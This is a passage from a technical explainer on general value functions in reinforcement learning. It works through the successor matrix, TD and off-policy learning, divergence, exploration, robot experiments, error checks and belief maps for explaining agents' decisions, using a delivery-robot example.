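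$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1.233&0\\0&1&0&1.636\\0&0&1.370&0\\0&0&0&1.818\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&0&0\\1&0.1&0.6\\1&0&0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2.233&0.123&0.740\\2.636&0&0.818\\1.370&0.137&0.822\\1.818&0&0.909\end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix is the inverse, and its entries are expected discounted visits. Its top row means that a robot taking the icy road makes one visit to the junction and 1.233 discounted visits to the ice. Each visit to the ice carries a 0.1 chance of a fall, which gives the 0.123. This matrix is Dayan's successor representation with actions added. *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) relates it to the fundamental matrix, a much older tool from Markov chain theory. Murphy starts the count at the next state instead of the present one, so under that convention the icy road's entry for itself would be 0.411 rather than 1.370.

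The inverse doesn't depend on the features, so the same matrix works for every feature that shares the policy and the discount. If residents ask for noise predictions, the engineers add a noise column to F and multiply again. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proves that this matrix of visits, scaled by 1 − γ, is invertible. Two different features therefore can't have the same GVF in every state and action, and someone with a feature's complete GVF could recover the feature.

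### An operator that evaluates but doesn't choose

Lin and colleagues compare their GVF operator with a similar one that agents use to find the best policy. This second operator adds up reward instead of outcome features, and it replaces Q(s′, π(s′)) with the maximum of Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′. It therefore uses the action with the highest current estimate in the next state, rather than the action a given policy would take. Because the estimates change from sweep to sweep, its policy can change too, whereas the GVF operator keeps the same policy throughout, even if that policy is bad. The second operator's sweeps converge to the action values of the best possible policy.

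*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains the difference geometrically. With a fixed policy, the update is a straight-line function of the guess. The maximizing update takes the highest of many such lines, one for each policy, so it has a kink wherever the best action changes. Both updates multiply the error by at most γ, but the maximizing version can't be solved with a single matrix inversion because of its kinks.

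Applying the maximizing operator to an outcome feature would give predictions for the wrong policy, as in HRA. Suppose the trip starts at a depot one step before the junction. The robot's policy takes the dry road, so the GVF operator predicts 0 falls from the depot. An operator that maximized falls would predict 0.9 × 0.123 = 0.111, which is correct only for a policy that takes the icy road. Engineers therefore use reward to find the policy first, then hold it fixed while they compute the GVFs.

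### Why 0.137 is not the chance of falling

A robot on the icy road falls on its first step with probability 0.1, on its second with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, on its third with probability 0.009, and so on. The true chance of a fall is the sum of these, 0.1/0.7, or about 0.143. The GVF multiplies the second term by 0.9, the third by 0.81, and so on, which lowers the total to about 0.137.

*General Value Function Networks* (2018) also treats discounting as a chance at each step that the count stops. Every trip on the icy road ends in a fall or a delivery, but the predictions for the two add up to only 0.959. The remaining 0.041 is the probability that the count stops before the trip ends.

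The gap is small for falls on this road, but for deliveries it can be large enough to reverse a comparison, because discounting lowers the prediction more when trips take longer. Every trip on the dry road ends in a delivery, yet the prediction at the junction is 0.818. On the gravel road, which is slow but perfectly safe, the prediction is 0.668. The icy road's prediction is higher than gravel's, at 0.740, even though one in seven of its trips fails.

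Setting γ to 1 avoids this, but the contraction proof relied on γ being below 1, so it no longer applies as it stands. *Linking PageRank, Time Reversal, and Policy Evaluation* (Avrachenkov, Gregoris and Litvak, 2026) gives the conditions under which the calculation still works. The agent must be certain to reach an end state eventually, and nothing may accumulate after that. The full matrix then has no inverse, so the engineers fix the predictions for the end states at 0 and solve for the rest. For the icy road, the divisor becomes 0.7 and the results are 1.429 steps, 0.143 falls and 0.857 deliveries. If the policy could send the robot round the block forever, the expected number of steps might be infinite, and the sweeps would then never converge.

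### What the calculation costs

A sweep has to visit every combination of state and action, look up each possible next state and update the prediction for each feature. The number of states is usually the main difficulty, because every variable that describes the situation multiplies it. If the robot had 1,000 possible locations, 100 battery levels, 5 levels of ice and 10 parcel weights, there would be 5 million states. Direct matrix inversion scales even worse, because the work for standard methods grows with the cube of the number of equations.

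The actions are easier to deal with because, as Chen and colleagues' equations show, the sweeps need to cover only the action the policy would take in each state. One last update then gives the predictions for all the other actions. This saves a lot of computation in a game such as Tug of War, where a player can have thousands of possible purchases.

Problems with 100,000 states are now easy. Avrachenkov and colleagues timed several methods on networks of that size, with a discount of 0.9 and a single reward to predict. The simplest method, which updates states one after another and uses each new value immediately, took between 0.08 and 1.4 seconds. They also proved that the problem can be converted into PageRank, the calculation Google used to rank web pages. When only 10 of the 100,000 states carried a reward, a PageRank method was faster on networks with a regular structure, in one case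 taking 0.07 seconds instead of 1.4. Many outcome features also occur in only a few states, such as falls that can happen only at a few icy corners. The tests used a type of random movement for which part of the PageRank calculation has a known formula, so PageRank methods may help less on other problems.

Gargiani and colleagues use a computing cluster to solve problems with millions of states exactly, including problems with discounts close to 1. Their software searches for the best policy and evaluates a fixed policy as one step of that search. Backgammon, with about 10²⁰ states, is too large for any cluster. At a billion updates per second, one sweep would take about 3,000 years.

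Extra features add less computation. Each one adds a column to every sweep, or one more multiplication if the inverse is already available. A feature with a different discount needs its own inverse. The predictions for different features can be computed independently unless one prediction is an input to another. *General Value Function Networks* allows such chains, and proves that the sweeps still converge if the inputs are weighted sums of other predictions and no chain forms a loop. It also gives an example of two predictions that each use the other as an input, with a discount of 0.95. If both start at the same nonzero value, each sweep multiplies that value by 1.95, so the predictions grow without limit.

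### When the policy changes

P^π includes the policy's choices, so the predictions must be recalculated when the policy changes. Suppose a software update makes the robot brake hard on every icy step, with a one-in-two chance of a fall each time. Its falls prediction for taking the icy road should rise from 0.123 to 0.818. The old table would still show 0.123, with no indication that the value was out of date.

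A change in the world has the same effect. *Uncertainty-aware transfer across tasks using hybrid model-based successor feature reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that any change in the transition probabilities changes the matrix of expected visits. If the city salts the ice, the engineers have to recompute the predictions even though the robot's software is the same. Either kind of change affects only the states from which the robot can reach the changed part, so the predictions for the dry road remain correct in both cases.

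One sweep is enough to test an old table, using the new policy and the current probabilities. If no entry changes, the table is still exact. After the braking update, one sweep moves the falls prediction on the icy road from 0.137 to 0.562, so the old figure is wrong. The engineers can then keep sweeping from the old table, since the method converges from any starting values. After a small change in the policy, this is usually faster than restarting from 0.

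## Learning the predictions from experience and checking them

The calculations so far used known probabilities for the two roads. Engineers of a real agent usually have only a record of what happened, for example that the robot was on the icy road, kept driving, and then fell, delivered its parcel or stayed on the road. Temporal-difference learning estimates the same predictions from such records.

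### From the operator to one step of experience

The Bellman GVF operator averages over every possible next state, so it needs the transition probabilities. One step of experience provides a single next state s′, which the world has drawn with those same probabilities. The learner puts this one state in place of the average. Because a single draw is noisy, it then moves its old estimate only a fraction α of the way to the result:

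$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[F(s,a)+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))-Q(s,a)\big]$$

The number α is the step size. The first two terms in the brackets are the target, and the whole bracket is the temporal-difference error.

Suppose the robot's current estimate of falls on the icy road is 0.10, and α is 0.1. The robot doesn't know the probability of a fall, so its falls feature is now 1 if it fell on this step and 0 if it didn't.

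| What happens on this step | Probability | Target | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 0.1 | 1 | 0.190 |
| Delivery | 0.6 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Still on the road | 0.3 | 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09 | 0.099 |

The average of the new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.1027. The operator would have given 0.1 + 0.27 × 0.10 = 0.127, and a tenth of the way from 0.10 to 0.127 is also 0.1027. So on average, the update moves one entry part of the way to the value the operator would give, without using the probabilities.

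In the last row the learner uses its own estimate as part of the target, which is called bootstrapping. This lets it update its predictions before a trip is over. If the estimate for taking the icy road from the junction is 0, moving onto the ice gives a target of 0.9 × 0.10, and the estimate rises to 0.009 before the trip ends. The alternative is to wait for the end and use the actual total, which doesn't depend on estimates that may be wrong but varies more from trip to trip. TD(λ) blends the two methods. It keeps a fading record of recent states and uses each new error to adjust the estimates for all of them, with λ running from 0 (pure bootstrapping) to 1 (equivalent to waiting). Modayil, White and colleagues, in *Acquiring a Broad Range of Empirical Knowledge in Real Time*, compared settings of λ on a robot's predictions of its light sensor. With λ at 0.9, the error was nearly identical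 to that of the best fixed weights, which they computed afterwards from the full log. With λ at 0, the error was slightly higher.

Even an estimate at the true value of 0.137 would rise to 0.223 after the next fall. For the estimates to settle, the step sizes must shrink slowly, for example as 1/*n* on the *n*th visit. Their sum must be infinite, so that the estimate can move any distance, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the noise dies out. Every action must also be tried in every state infinitely often. Lin et al. and Ruggeri et al. both assume these conditions in their convergence proofs.

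Many engineers keep the step size α constant and accept some jitter in the predictions, because the world may change. Sutton and colleagues had a robot learn to predict how long one of its wheels would take to stop. They moved the robot from carpet to a stand that held it in the air, then to a wood floor. The prediction adjusted after each change, which it could hardly have done if the step size had shrunk to almost zero.

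### Learning about the road not taken

The requirement to try every action is awkward for explanation because the robot's greedy policy never takes the icy road, so it could make deliveries for years without collecting any data about that road. Comparing the two roads requires predictions for both, which Ruggeri and colleagues give as their reason for learning off-policy. The robot has to follow a different policy, called the behaviour policy, that takes the icy road now and then, while the predictions remain about the greedy policy, called the target policy.

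The update already allows for this, because the action *a* can be anything the robot tried, and the target policy enters only through π(s′), the action it would take next. In the earlier example, the robot brakes hard on 5% of icy steps while exploring. If it drives for one step, stays on the road and then brakes, the update for the driving step disregards the braking. It uses the prediction for continuing to drive, because the greedy policy would have done that. With enough data, the falls estimate for driving on the icy road approaches 0.137. If the learner used the action the robot actually took next, the estimate would approach the exploring policy's figure of 0.145.

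TD(λ) needs a further correction because it passes later errors back to earlier states, and exploration may have caused a later fall. The usual remedy is to weight each action by its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. Driving gets a ratio of 1/0.95, about 1.05. Braking gets 0, so a fall caused by braking never counts against the earlier decision to drive. The ratios are multiplied together along the trip, and their product can become enormous. If the behaviour policy picks the target policy's action one time in five, ten matching steps in a row give a weight of almost 10 million. White, Modayil and Sutton (2012), in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, mention an earlier method based on such weights that can learn exponentially slowly.

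Off-policy learning also lets one stream of experience train many predictions. Sutton and colleagues point out that a robot's behaviour will match a given target policy only occasionally, and rarely for more than a few steps. An off-policy learner can use these short matches, whereas an on-policy learner needs matches that last until the count ends. In one of their experiments, a robot spun at random for 100,000 steps while eight learners each learned to maximize a different sensor reading. All eight learned near-optimal policies. Learning one policy on-policy took about 25,000 steps, so learning all eight separately would have taken about 200,000, twice as many.

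### Why learning can diverge

Off-policy updates are safe when an agent stores its predictions in a table. Most agents have too many states for a table, so they use function approximation, a formula or neural network with adjustable weights that many states share. Combining function approximation with bootstrapping and off-policy data, known as the deadly triad, can make the predictions grow without limit.

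A small example produces the problem. A road has a patch of thin ice followed by a patch of thick ice, and the learner describes each patch only by its thickness, 1 or 2. It predicts falls by multiplying the thickness by a single weight *w*, which gives *w* on the thin patch and 2*w* on the thick one. The ice is harmless, so the correct weight is 0. The learner starts with *w* at 0.1 and uses a step size of 0.1 and the usual discount of 0.9.

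When the robot drives from the thin patch to the thick one, the target is 0.9 × 2*w* = 1.8*w*. That is 0.8*w* above the estimate, so the learner raises *w* by 8%. When the robot drives off the thick patch, the trip ends and the target is 0, which is 2*w* below the estimate. The learner changes *w* in proportion to both the error and the thickness, so it lowers *w* by 0.1 × 2 × 2*w*, or 40%. A full trip includes both steps and shrinks *w* by about a third, so the prediction soon approaches 0.

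Now suppose the exploring robot always turns back when it reaches the thick ice. The data then contain no example of driving across it, so the only change to *w* is the 8% increase per trip. After 100 trips, *w* has grown from 0.1 to about 220, which is a prediction of 220 falls on a road where the robot has never fallen. The growth continues because each increase in *w* also raises the prediction for the thick ice, which raises the next target.

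Removing any one of the three ingredients breaks the loop. Data from the target policy would include the thick ice and its 40% correction. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual number of falls, which is 0. A table would store a separate number for each patch, so the estimate for the thin ice could still be wrong, but it would approach 0.9 times a fixed number instead of diverging.

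The gradient method GQ(λ), which Sutton and colleagues use in Horde, keeps all three and changes the update. Ordinary temporal-difference learning treats the target as fixed, although changing the weights also moves the target. GQ(λ) accounts for this movement. It keeps a second set of weights, *h*, that learns what temporal-difference error to expect from the present inputs, and it uses them to subtract a correction from the main update. With λ at 0, the main update is

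$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha\big[\delta\,\phi-\gamma\,(h\cdot\phi)\,\bar\phi'\big]$$

where δ is the temporal-difference error, φ is the present input and φ̄′ is the average next input under the target policy. On the thin ice, φ is 1 and φ̄′ is 2. Once *h* has settled at the usual error of 0.8*w*, the correction is 0.9 × 0.8*w* × 2 = 1.44*w*. The bracket changes from 0.8*w* to −0.64*w*, so *w* now shrinks by 6.4% per trip instead of growing by 8%. The extra work per step grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

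The correction works only if *h* adapts quickly enough as *w* changes. In this example, with a step size of 0.1 for *w*, the weights still diverge if the step size for *h* is below about 0.085. White and colleagues had the same problem on a robot using GTD(λ), a closely related method with a proof of convergence for off-policy data. Some of their predictions diverged in earlier runs, which used larger step sizes for the main weights and smaller ones for the second set, but none diverged in the run they reported.

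Agents with deep networks generally rely on other safeguards. Lin and colleagues compute their targets from a copy of the network that changes more slowly, and train on randomly chosen past steps. These measures help in practice, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that such methods have no general guarantee of convergence.

### Which actions are worth trying

Off-policy learning leaves open how the robot should explore. Acting at random is simple but wastes effort on outcomes that are easy to predict. Jain, Hanna and Precup (2024), in *Adaptive Exploration for Data-Efficient General Value Function Evaluations*, describe GVFExplorer, which instead tries actions more often when their totals vary more. The reasoning is statistical: one trial is enough to learn an outcome that never changes, whereas a variable one needs many trials before its average is reliable. For target policies π₁, π₂ and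 so on, the behaviour policy chooses action *a* with a probability proportional to

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \pi_i(a\mid s)^2\,M_i(s,a)}$$

where Mᵢ(s, a) is the variance of the discounted total for prediction *i*. The system learns these variances with a second temporal-difference learner alongside the predictions. Jain and colleagues prove that each revision of the behaviour policy leaves the total variance the same or lower, although the working system has to use estimates of the variances in place of the true ones.

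GVFExplorer was tested in simulation against alternatives such as uniform random actions and following each target policy in turn. In a 20 × 20 grid, where the matrix inverse described earlier gave the exact predictions, GVFExplorer had lower errors than the alternatives, averaged over 25 runs. This held with two predictions, with 40 predictions (ten features for each of four policies) and with a feature whose value drifted over time. GVFExplorer also reduced error faster in two simulated walking and running tasks, though those averages cover only five runs. Features on very different scales could cause trouble, because the feature with the largest numbers would attract most of the exploration.

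The formula is inadequate for comparing actions because it multiplies each variance by the squared probability that a target policy takes the action, so an action that no target policy takes scores 0. If the only target is the robot's greedy policy, the icy road gets only the small minimum of exploration that the system gives every action. The engineers could fix this by adding a second target policy that takes the icy road and then drives on as usual. If falls were the only feature, the formula would then send nearly all trips over the ice, because the number of falls on the dry road is always 0 and needs few samples to estimate. This is an efficient way to collect data, but on a real street the robot would have to fall many times.

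### Thousands of predictions on one robot

Experiments on a physical robot show that learning the predictions takes little computation. The robot has 53 sensor and software readings, including light, heat, magnetic fields and motor currents. Software converts them into 6,065 yes-or-no inputs, of which exactly 457 are on at any moment. Every prediction is a weighted sum of these same inputs. The robot updates its predictions ten times a second.

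| | Modayil and colleagues | White and colleagues, with test runs | White and colleagues, without test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 2,160 | 795 | 1,000 |
| Target policies | The robot's own wall-following | 5, each repeating one action | 1,000, generated at random |
| Longest time span | 8 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Running time | 3 hours 20 minutes | 7.3 hours | 7 hours |
| Computing time per 100 ms step | 55 ms | 45 ms | 85 ms |

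The first two experiments ran on ordinary dual-core laptops and the third on a four-core desktop. To compare sensors with different units, the researchers divided each prediction's squared error by the variance of the totals it was meant to predict. A score of 1 means the prediction is no better than always predicting the average total. In the experiment by Modayil and colleagues, all 2,160 predictions finished below 1, and most of the improvement came in the first half hour. The 795 predictions in the experiment by White and colleagues also finished below 1 on average, without being tuned individually.

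The largest of these sets describes only what would happen if the robot kept following walls, as it was already doing, so it can't be used to compare actions. The 795 predictions are more useful for this because they cover driving forward, reversing, turning either way and stopping. But their target policies repeat one action indefinitely, whereas comparing two roads requires predicting what happens after one unusual action followed by normal behaviour.

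### Checking against rollouts

The most direct way to check a prediction is with a rollout. The engineers place a simulated robot at the junction, make it take the icy road, and let its policy drive until the trip ends, then add up the discounted features. The average over many rollouts approaches the true GVF and doesn't depend on the network's estimates.

Precise estimates require many rollouts. Discounted falls on the icy road have a standard deviation of about 0.30 from trip to trip, so an average of 100 rollouts has a typical error of 0.03, and an average of 10,000 has one of 0.003. Rare events require even more rollouts. If the robot fell on only one trip in 10,000, a batch of 1,000 rollouts would have a 90% chance of containing no falls.

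Rollouts can replace trained GVFs when a simulator can start from any state, runs quickly and resembles the real world, and when people want answers about only a few situations. They can also answer questions that nobody thought of during training. TalkToAgent uses rollouts this way for its water tanks. But Lin and colleagues note that simulating at explanation time can take a lot of computation or be impossible. Checking the wall-following robot's eight-second predictions ten times a second, with 1,000 rollouts of 80 steps each time, would require simulating 800,000 steps per second. Somebody would also have to build a simulator of the robot's lights, motors and walls.

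A model learned from data could replace a hand-built simulator, but Ruggeri and colleagues warn that its small errors accumulate over a long rollout. If each simulated step has a 99% chance of being right, a run of 100 steps has a 37% chance of being right throughout. Bootstrapping makes a GVF depend on its own estimates too, but the GVF doesn't have to reproduce every detail of the intermediate steps.

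Rollouts also can't reveal a fault that the simulator and the training data share. If the engineers trained the GVFs in a simulator whose ice is rougher than real ice, the GVFs will underestimate falls on a real street. Rollouts in the same simulator will still confirm the predictions, because they only check how well the GVFs learned what happens in that simulator.

On a physical robot, the equivalent of a rollout is a test run. Sutton and colleagues repeatedly drove their robot towards a wall and found that the predicted time to impact closely matched the actual time. White and colleagues interrupted their robot's random behaviour about every five seconds, made it follow one of the five target policies for five seconds and compared the totals with the predictions. The tests took up half of the data. Testing a single two-second prediction would have taken more than 30 seconds, because later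 steps still contribute to a discounted total. Testing 1,000 policies this way would not have been feasible.

For those policies, the researchers used an indirect measure that the learner can compute from its second set of weights without stopping. It estimates how much each prediction disagrees with the one a step later, counting only disagreement that the inputs can express. In a six-hour run with 265 predictions, they reset all the main weights partway through, and the measure rose and fell much as the test-run errors did. It still measures consistency, so a low value doesn't prove a prediction is correct.

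### How large the errors are

Lin and colleagues used rollouts to measure how accurate their agents' GVFs were throughout training. At each checkpoint they ran the current policy to collect test states, simulated every available action from those states and calculated the mean squared error, averaging over ten complete training runs. The error fell steadily in Lunar Lander and Tug of War, but in Cart Pole it rose sharply before falling sharply.

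The error rose because the episodes got longer, not because the agent was getting worse at learning. An untrained agent drops the pole almost at once, and a very short future is easy to predict. As the policy improves, the pole stays up longer and there is more to predict. With the discount of 0.99, an indicator that is always on adds up to 9.6 over 10 steps and to 99.3 over the full 500. An error of 10% is therefore about 1 in the first case and 10 in the second, and the squared error is about 100 times larger. The error fell again as the policy approached its best performance. An error curve is thus hard to interpret without the episode lengths at each point.

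Ruggeri and colleagues compared their predictions with exact answers in a small simulated city, where a taxi collects a passenger, can run out of fuel and has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic on each move. Their system predicts the probability of an event at each of the next 30 steps separately, instead of a discounted total. They ran the policy for 10,000 episodes and measured the errors in the states it visited, both for the action the policy chose and for the ones it didn't choose. The figures are averages over ten runs.

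| Event | Mean squared error, chosen | Mean squared error, rejected | Largest error, chosen | Largest error, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 0.00019 | 0.00011 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Pick-up | 0.00010 | 0.00009 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Refuel | 0.00004 | 0.00016 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Out of fuel | 0.000004 | 0.000007 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Traffic | 0.00025 | 0.00024 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Move | 0.00049 | 0.00059 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

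Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable, and the average errors are small. Even the worst mean squared error, 0.00059, corresponds to a typical error of about 0.024 in a probability. The largest errors are much less reassuring, because an error of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1 could make a likely event look unlikely. Given the mean squared error, at most about one prediction in 1,000 could be that far off, but a person reading a single explanation can't tell whether it contains such an error. For four of the six events, the largest error was clearly higher for rejected actions, which make up half of every comparison.

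The very low average for running out of fuel needs careful interpretation, because a predictor can have a low error on a rare event without having learned anything. If an event has a one-in-1,000 chance at every step, a predictor that always answers 0 has a mean squared error of one in a million. Dividing the error by the variance, as in the robot experiments, makes this problem visible.

Ruggeri and colleagues also noticed that their errors were mostly underestimates, which they attribute partly to starting every prediction at 0. Underestimating harmful events is unsafe. If the delivery robot has taken the icy road only ten times, there is about a one-in-five chance that it has never fallen there, in which case a falls prediction that started at 0 will still be 0. The icy road would then look as safe as the dry one because the robot had hardly tried it. Starting the predictions of harmful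 events at a high value would make them more likely to overestimate the danger while learning is unfinished. Showing how often the robot had tried each action would also help.

### Catching impossible predictions

Some errors are visible without any simulation. Lin and colleagues found that the Tug of War agent with 131 features predicted negative numbers of surviving units for some parts of the map. They suggest adding an output function that replaces negative values with 0. The corrected prediction could still be wrong, since the true number might be five, and the 0 would hide the evidence that training had gone wrong. It therefore makes sense to count the negative predictions before correcting them.

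The researchers had already built some limits into the networks. For example, the outputs for which base will fall or end up weakest are always between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. These limits guarantee only that the numbers are possible, so an agent could still assign 90% to the wrong base.

Relations between predictions provide a stricter test. Every robot trip ends in one fall or one delivery, so the discounted numbers of steps, falls and deliveries must satisfy

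$$\text{falls}+\text{deliveries}=\text{steps}-\frac{\text{steps}-1}{\gamma}$$

The exact predictions for taking the icy road from the junction are 2.233 steps, 0.123 falls and 0.740 deliveries, and both sides of the equation equal 0.863. Suppose a network predicted 2.2 steps, 0.12 falls and 0.60 deliveries. Each number looks plausible, but the left side is 0.72 and the right side is 0.87, so at least one prediction must be wrong. A network can also pass this test with wrong predictions, for instance by predicting the same numbers for every road.

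### Accurate but useless

Kearney, Koop and Pilarski question whether accuracy is the right thing to check, arguing that agents learn predictions in order to use them and that a prediction with lower measured error may be less useful. Their first example is a signal that is usually 0 and occasionally jumps to 1 for a while. One estimate always repeats the signal's latest value. The other rises before each jump and falls before the signal drops, but its values are somewhat off. Over the period they show, the repeating estimate has the lower total error, although it gives no warning of the jumps. A collision detector that worked like this would report each collision just after it happened.

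They then tested the idea in the video game Minecraft. An agent moved around a walled 30-by-30-block pen, seeing only 100 randomly chosen pixels of each image and sensing whether it was touching something. It had to predict whether it would feel a wall if it reached out. One learner received a detailed encoding of the agent's observations. The other received a single input that was always 1, which gave it no information about where the agent was. This second learner could only adjust its one weight to follow recent events, and it predicted a wall only when the agent was already touching one.

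Kearney and colleagues scored both learners with RUPEE, a running estimate of error that doesn't require test runs. Over 250,000 steps and 30 trials, the uninformed learner accumulated less error. Its flaw became clear when they used each learner's touch prediction as the feature for two more GVFs, which predicted whether the agent would feel a wall after turning left or right. The GVFs built on the uninformed prediction had only slightly higher error scores, but their predictions were badly wrong. As the agent approached a wall and turned left, one predicted a wall on the agent's right before it had turned, and the other predicted a wall on the agent's left even as it turned away.

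This is strong evidence against relying on the error score, but weaker evidence against accuracy itself. RUPEE, like the measure for the 1,000 policies, ignores errors that a learner's inputs can't express, and a learner with one constant input can express almost nothing. Under Horde's definition, a prediction is accurate if it matches the true value in every state, so the uninformed prediction was inaccurate. Comparing predictions with actual totals can reveal such a learner. In the light-sensor test of Modayil and colleagues, a predictor with a single constant input had the highest error of all the methods. Freezing the weights before testing would also reveal it, because its prediction would then be the same in every state.

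Even a perfectly accurate prediction may not be useful. For example, the delivery robot could predict how many times it will pass through the junction on this trip. The answer is 1 for both roads, so the prediction wouldn't help to choose between them or explain the choice.

As a remedy, Kearney and colleagues propose examining how a prediction was learned. They give each input its own step size, which shrinks as learning about that input settles down, and then divide the size of the input's weight by its step size. A high result means that the prediction depends heavily on an input whose role has become stable. In Minecraft, this measure separated the informed touch prediction from the uninformed one, which the step sizes alone had not done. It lets people check whether a prediction relies on relevant inputs without knowing the true answer. For a person watching the delivery robot, a simpler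 test of usefulness is whether the falls prediction rises while there is still time to choose the other road.

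## Tying the predictions to the agent's own decisions

A falls prediction can rise well before a fall and still have no influence on the robot's decisions. Suppose engineers train GVFs on a finished robot's driving records. The robot's software chooses a road by its action values and never uses the new predictions. Raising the falls prediction for the dry road from 0 to 0.9 would not stop the robot from taking that road.

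Predictions like these are descriptive, meaning they are correct if they match what happens under the policy. A faithful prediction has to match what the agent bases its decision on. The two often agree, because a well-trained agent's action values reflect real outcomes. They differ when the agent has learned something false, or when its decision doesn't depend on the predicted quantity.

### What action values leave open

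Yau and colleagues prove that it is impossible in general to recover the expected future from the action values it produced, because agents with the same action values can expect different futures. Their counterexample is a small decision tree, and the same argument works for the delivery robot.

Suppose the robot leaves a yard and reaches a fork, where it can deliver the parcel in one step by driving either through the park or past the station. Each step has a reward of −1 and delivery adds 10, so the last step has a reward of 9 on either route. The action values are 9 for the park, 9 for the station and −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1 for leaving the yard. One robot breaks ties by choosing the park and another by choosing the station. Their action values are identical, but the GVF for drives through the park, evaluated from the yard, is 0.9 for the first robot and 0 for the second. A method that uses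 only the action values must make the same prediction for both robots, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

Ties are not the only source of ambiguity, since the icy and gravel roads have equal action values but different risks of a fall.

A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS noted that the single counterexample behind the theorem in Yau and colleagues' paper shows only that such an explanation is not always possible. If no actions tie for the highest value and the engineers know the transition probabilities, they can read the greedy policy off the action values and compute its GVFs exactly.

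The theorem also doesn't rule out an observer learning a fixed policy's GVFs by watching it. A few trips from the yard are enough to show which route each robot takes, and temporal-difference learning can turn a record of those trips into predictions. This works because the record contains information that the action values lack. The resulting GVFs describe behavior, so they can accurately predict what the robot will do without showing what it learned to expect.

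Action values are also only a small part of what a neural network computes. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for an agent's expected future in its internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on these activations. Some probes predicted, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Others predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and in which direction. Both kinds did far better than probes that received only the puzzle itself.

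The researchers then tested whether these internal predictions affected behaviour. They built levels with a short and a long solution, and added the probes' learned directions to the activations to make the agent represent the long one. When they changed how the agent represented its own path, it took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the network layer, compared with about 30% for random directions of similar size. For box routes, the success rate was 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random directions. This is good evidence that people can sometimes recover faithful predictions from a trained agent, but they have to guess in advance which quantities the agent represents and confirm the guess by intervening.

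### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues take a different route and collect the missing information during training. Alongside each action value, their agent keeps a belief map, which is a table of expected discounted future visits to every state-action pair. It is a learned version of the matrix of visits from the exact calculation. The update has the same form as for any GVF:

$$H(s,a)\leftarrow H(s,a)+\alpha\big[\mathbf{1}_{s,a}+\gamma\,H(s',a^*)-H(s,a)\big]$$

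H(s, a) is the whole map for action *a* in state *s*. The term **1** is a map with a 1 at the present state-action pair and 0 everywhere else, and *a*\* is the action with the highest current action value in the next state.

The table below covers two trips by the robot from the yard, both on the park route. The step size is 0.5, and all entries start at 0.

| After | Action value of leaving the yard | Mapped visits to "leave yard" | Mapped visits to "drive through park" | Visits × rewards |
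|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Trip 2 | 1.275 | 0.75 | 0.225 | −0.75 + 2.025 = 1.275 |
| Many trips | 7.1 | 1 | 0.9 | −1 + 8.1 = 7.1 |

Yau and colleagues prove by induction that the last column always equals the action value. Both sides start at 0. If they match before an update, multiplying each term of the map's update by the rewards turns **1** into the present reward and H(s′, a\*) into the next action value. This gives the update for the action value, so the two sides still match afterwards. The proof requires a fixed reward for each state-action pair, and both updates must use the same step size, discount and next action.

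Starting the action values at 0 makes them match the map exactly throughout training. If they started at 5, the map would not match them at first, but the gap would shrink with further updates.

A map can be consistent with the action value and still misdescribe what the robot will do. Suppose the robot's preference between the park and the station switches back and forth during training. The map could then hold 0.45 visits to each route, and −1 + 0.45 × 9 + 0.45 × 9 is still 7.1. The map would match the action value but describe a mixture of routes that neither tie-breaking rule produces.

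The exact guarantee fails for deep networks. Their weights start at random values, so the map and the action values don't match at first. An update for one state also changes the outputs for other states, and these changes differ between the network that stores the map and the one that stores the action values. Engineers can still multiply the map by the rewards and measure how far the result is from the action values. A map for every state-action pair also becomes very large, because its number of entries is the square of the number of pairs. A robot with 5 million states and two actions in each would need 100 trillion entries.

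### What the agent learned and what happens

Another reviewer of Yau and colleagues' paper asked what a belief map adds to simulating the policy. The answer is that the map comes from the agent's training data, which may misrepresent the world. Yau and colleagues show this with an agent that learned blackjack from a small, fixed set of stored steps. In blackjack, a player draws cards to get close to 21 but loses immediately, or "goes bust", by going over. The agent's map reflects the few hands in its data, whose outcomes can differ greatly from the real odds.

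For example, suppose the data contained only three draws on a hand of 18, and the cards happened to be an ace, a 2 and a 3. The agent would learn that drawing on 18 is safe, and its belief map would show no chance of going bust. If every rank is equally likely, the real chance is 10 in 13, or 77%.

A GVF trained later on plenty of new games would predict 0.77. That is the right number for somebody deciding whether to bet on this agent, but it would be misleading as an explanation, since the agent draws because the 77% risk was absent from its data. The belief map's prediction of 0 is false about the game but correctly accounts for the decision. Engineers who have both numbers can compare them to see what the agent got wrong.

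The meta-reviewer of Yau and colleagues' paper objected that it relies on such mismatches without showing that they occur in realistic settings. The objection is fair given the paper's evidence, but mismatches are likely wherever an agent has little experience of an action, as with the blackjack agent and the delivery robot that has driven on ice ten times without falling.

Another reviewer asked whether people could use the belief maps to change the agent's behaviour. In this design, editing a map would not change behaviour, because the map records how an action value came about and the agent chooses using the action value alone. Yau and colleagues warn that such explanations may lead people to attribute the wrong intentions to an agent.

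### An agent that computes its values from its predictions

The embedded self-prediction (ESP) model, which Lin and colleagues introduced, removes the separate route from state to action value. One network predicts the GVFs, and a second part, the combining function, turns that vector into a single action value:

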